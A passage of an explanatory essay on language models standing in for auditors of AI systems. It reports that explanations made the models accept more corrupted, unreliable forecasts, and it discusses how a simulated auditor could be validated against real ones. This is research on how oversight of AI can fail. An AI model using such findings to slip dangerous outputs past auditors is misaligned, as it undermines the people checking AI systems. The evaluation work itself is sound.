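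The fifth experiment is more worrying for safety teams. The researchers corrupted some of the forecasting system's inputs and asked the models whether each forecast was reliable. Explanations halved the share of unreliable forecasts that the models caught, from 30% to 15%, and raised the share of sound forecasts that they accepted from 95.0% to 98.3%. So explanations made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable. An auditor who reacted the same way would approve more of the dangerous models.

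Whether auditors would react that way is unknown, and the large number of judgements doesn't help much. All 2,730 came from two language models, so they resemble many answers from two people more than answers from a large sample. A language model also processes the whole explanation every time, while a tired auditor may skip to the last line. The model's confidence rating is generated text that could change with the wording of the prompt, and unlike an auditor's rating, it has no professional consequences. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in people, but the physicians became better calibrated with written reasons, which is a reason not to assume so.

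The organisers can test a simulated auditor by giving it the same packets as a group of real ones. It has to predict not only the real auditors' average confidence but also how their confidence and accuracy change when they get the tool, including on models and tools that the organisers didn't use to tune it. If it does, the organisers can use it to try dozens of report formats and take the best few to real auditors. A simulation that has been checked only against crowdworkers would still need to be tested against real auditors, since it may match how crowdworkers respond but not how auditors do.
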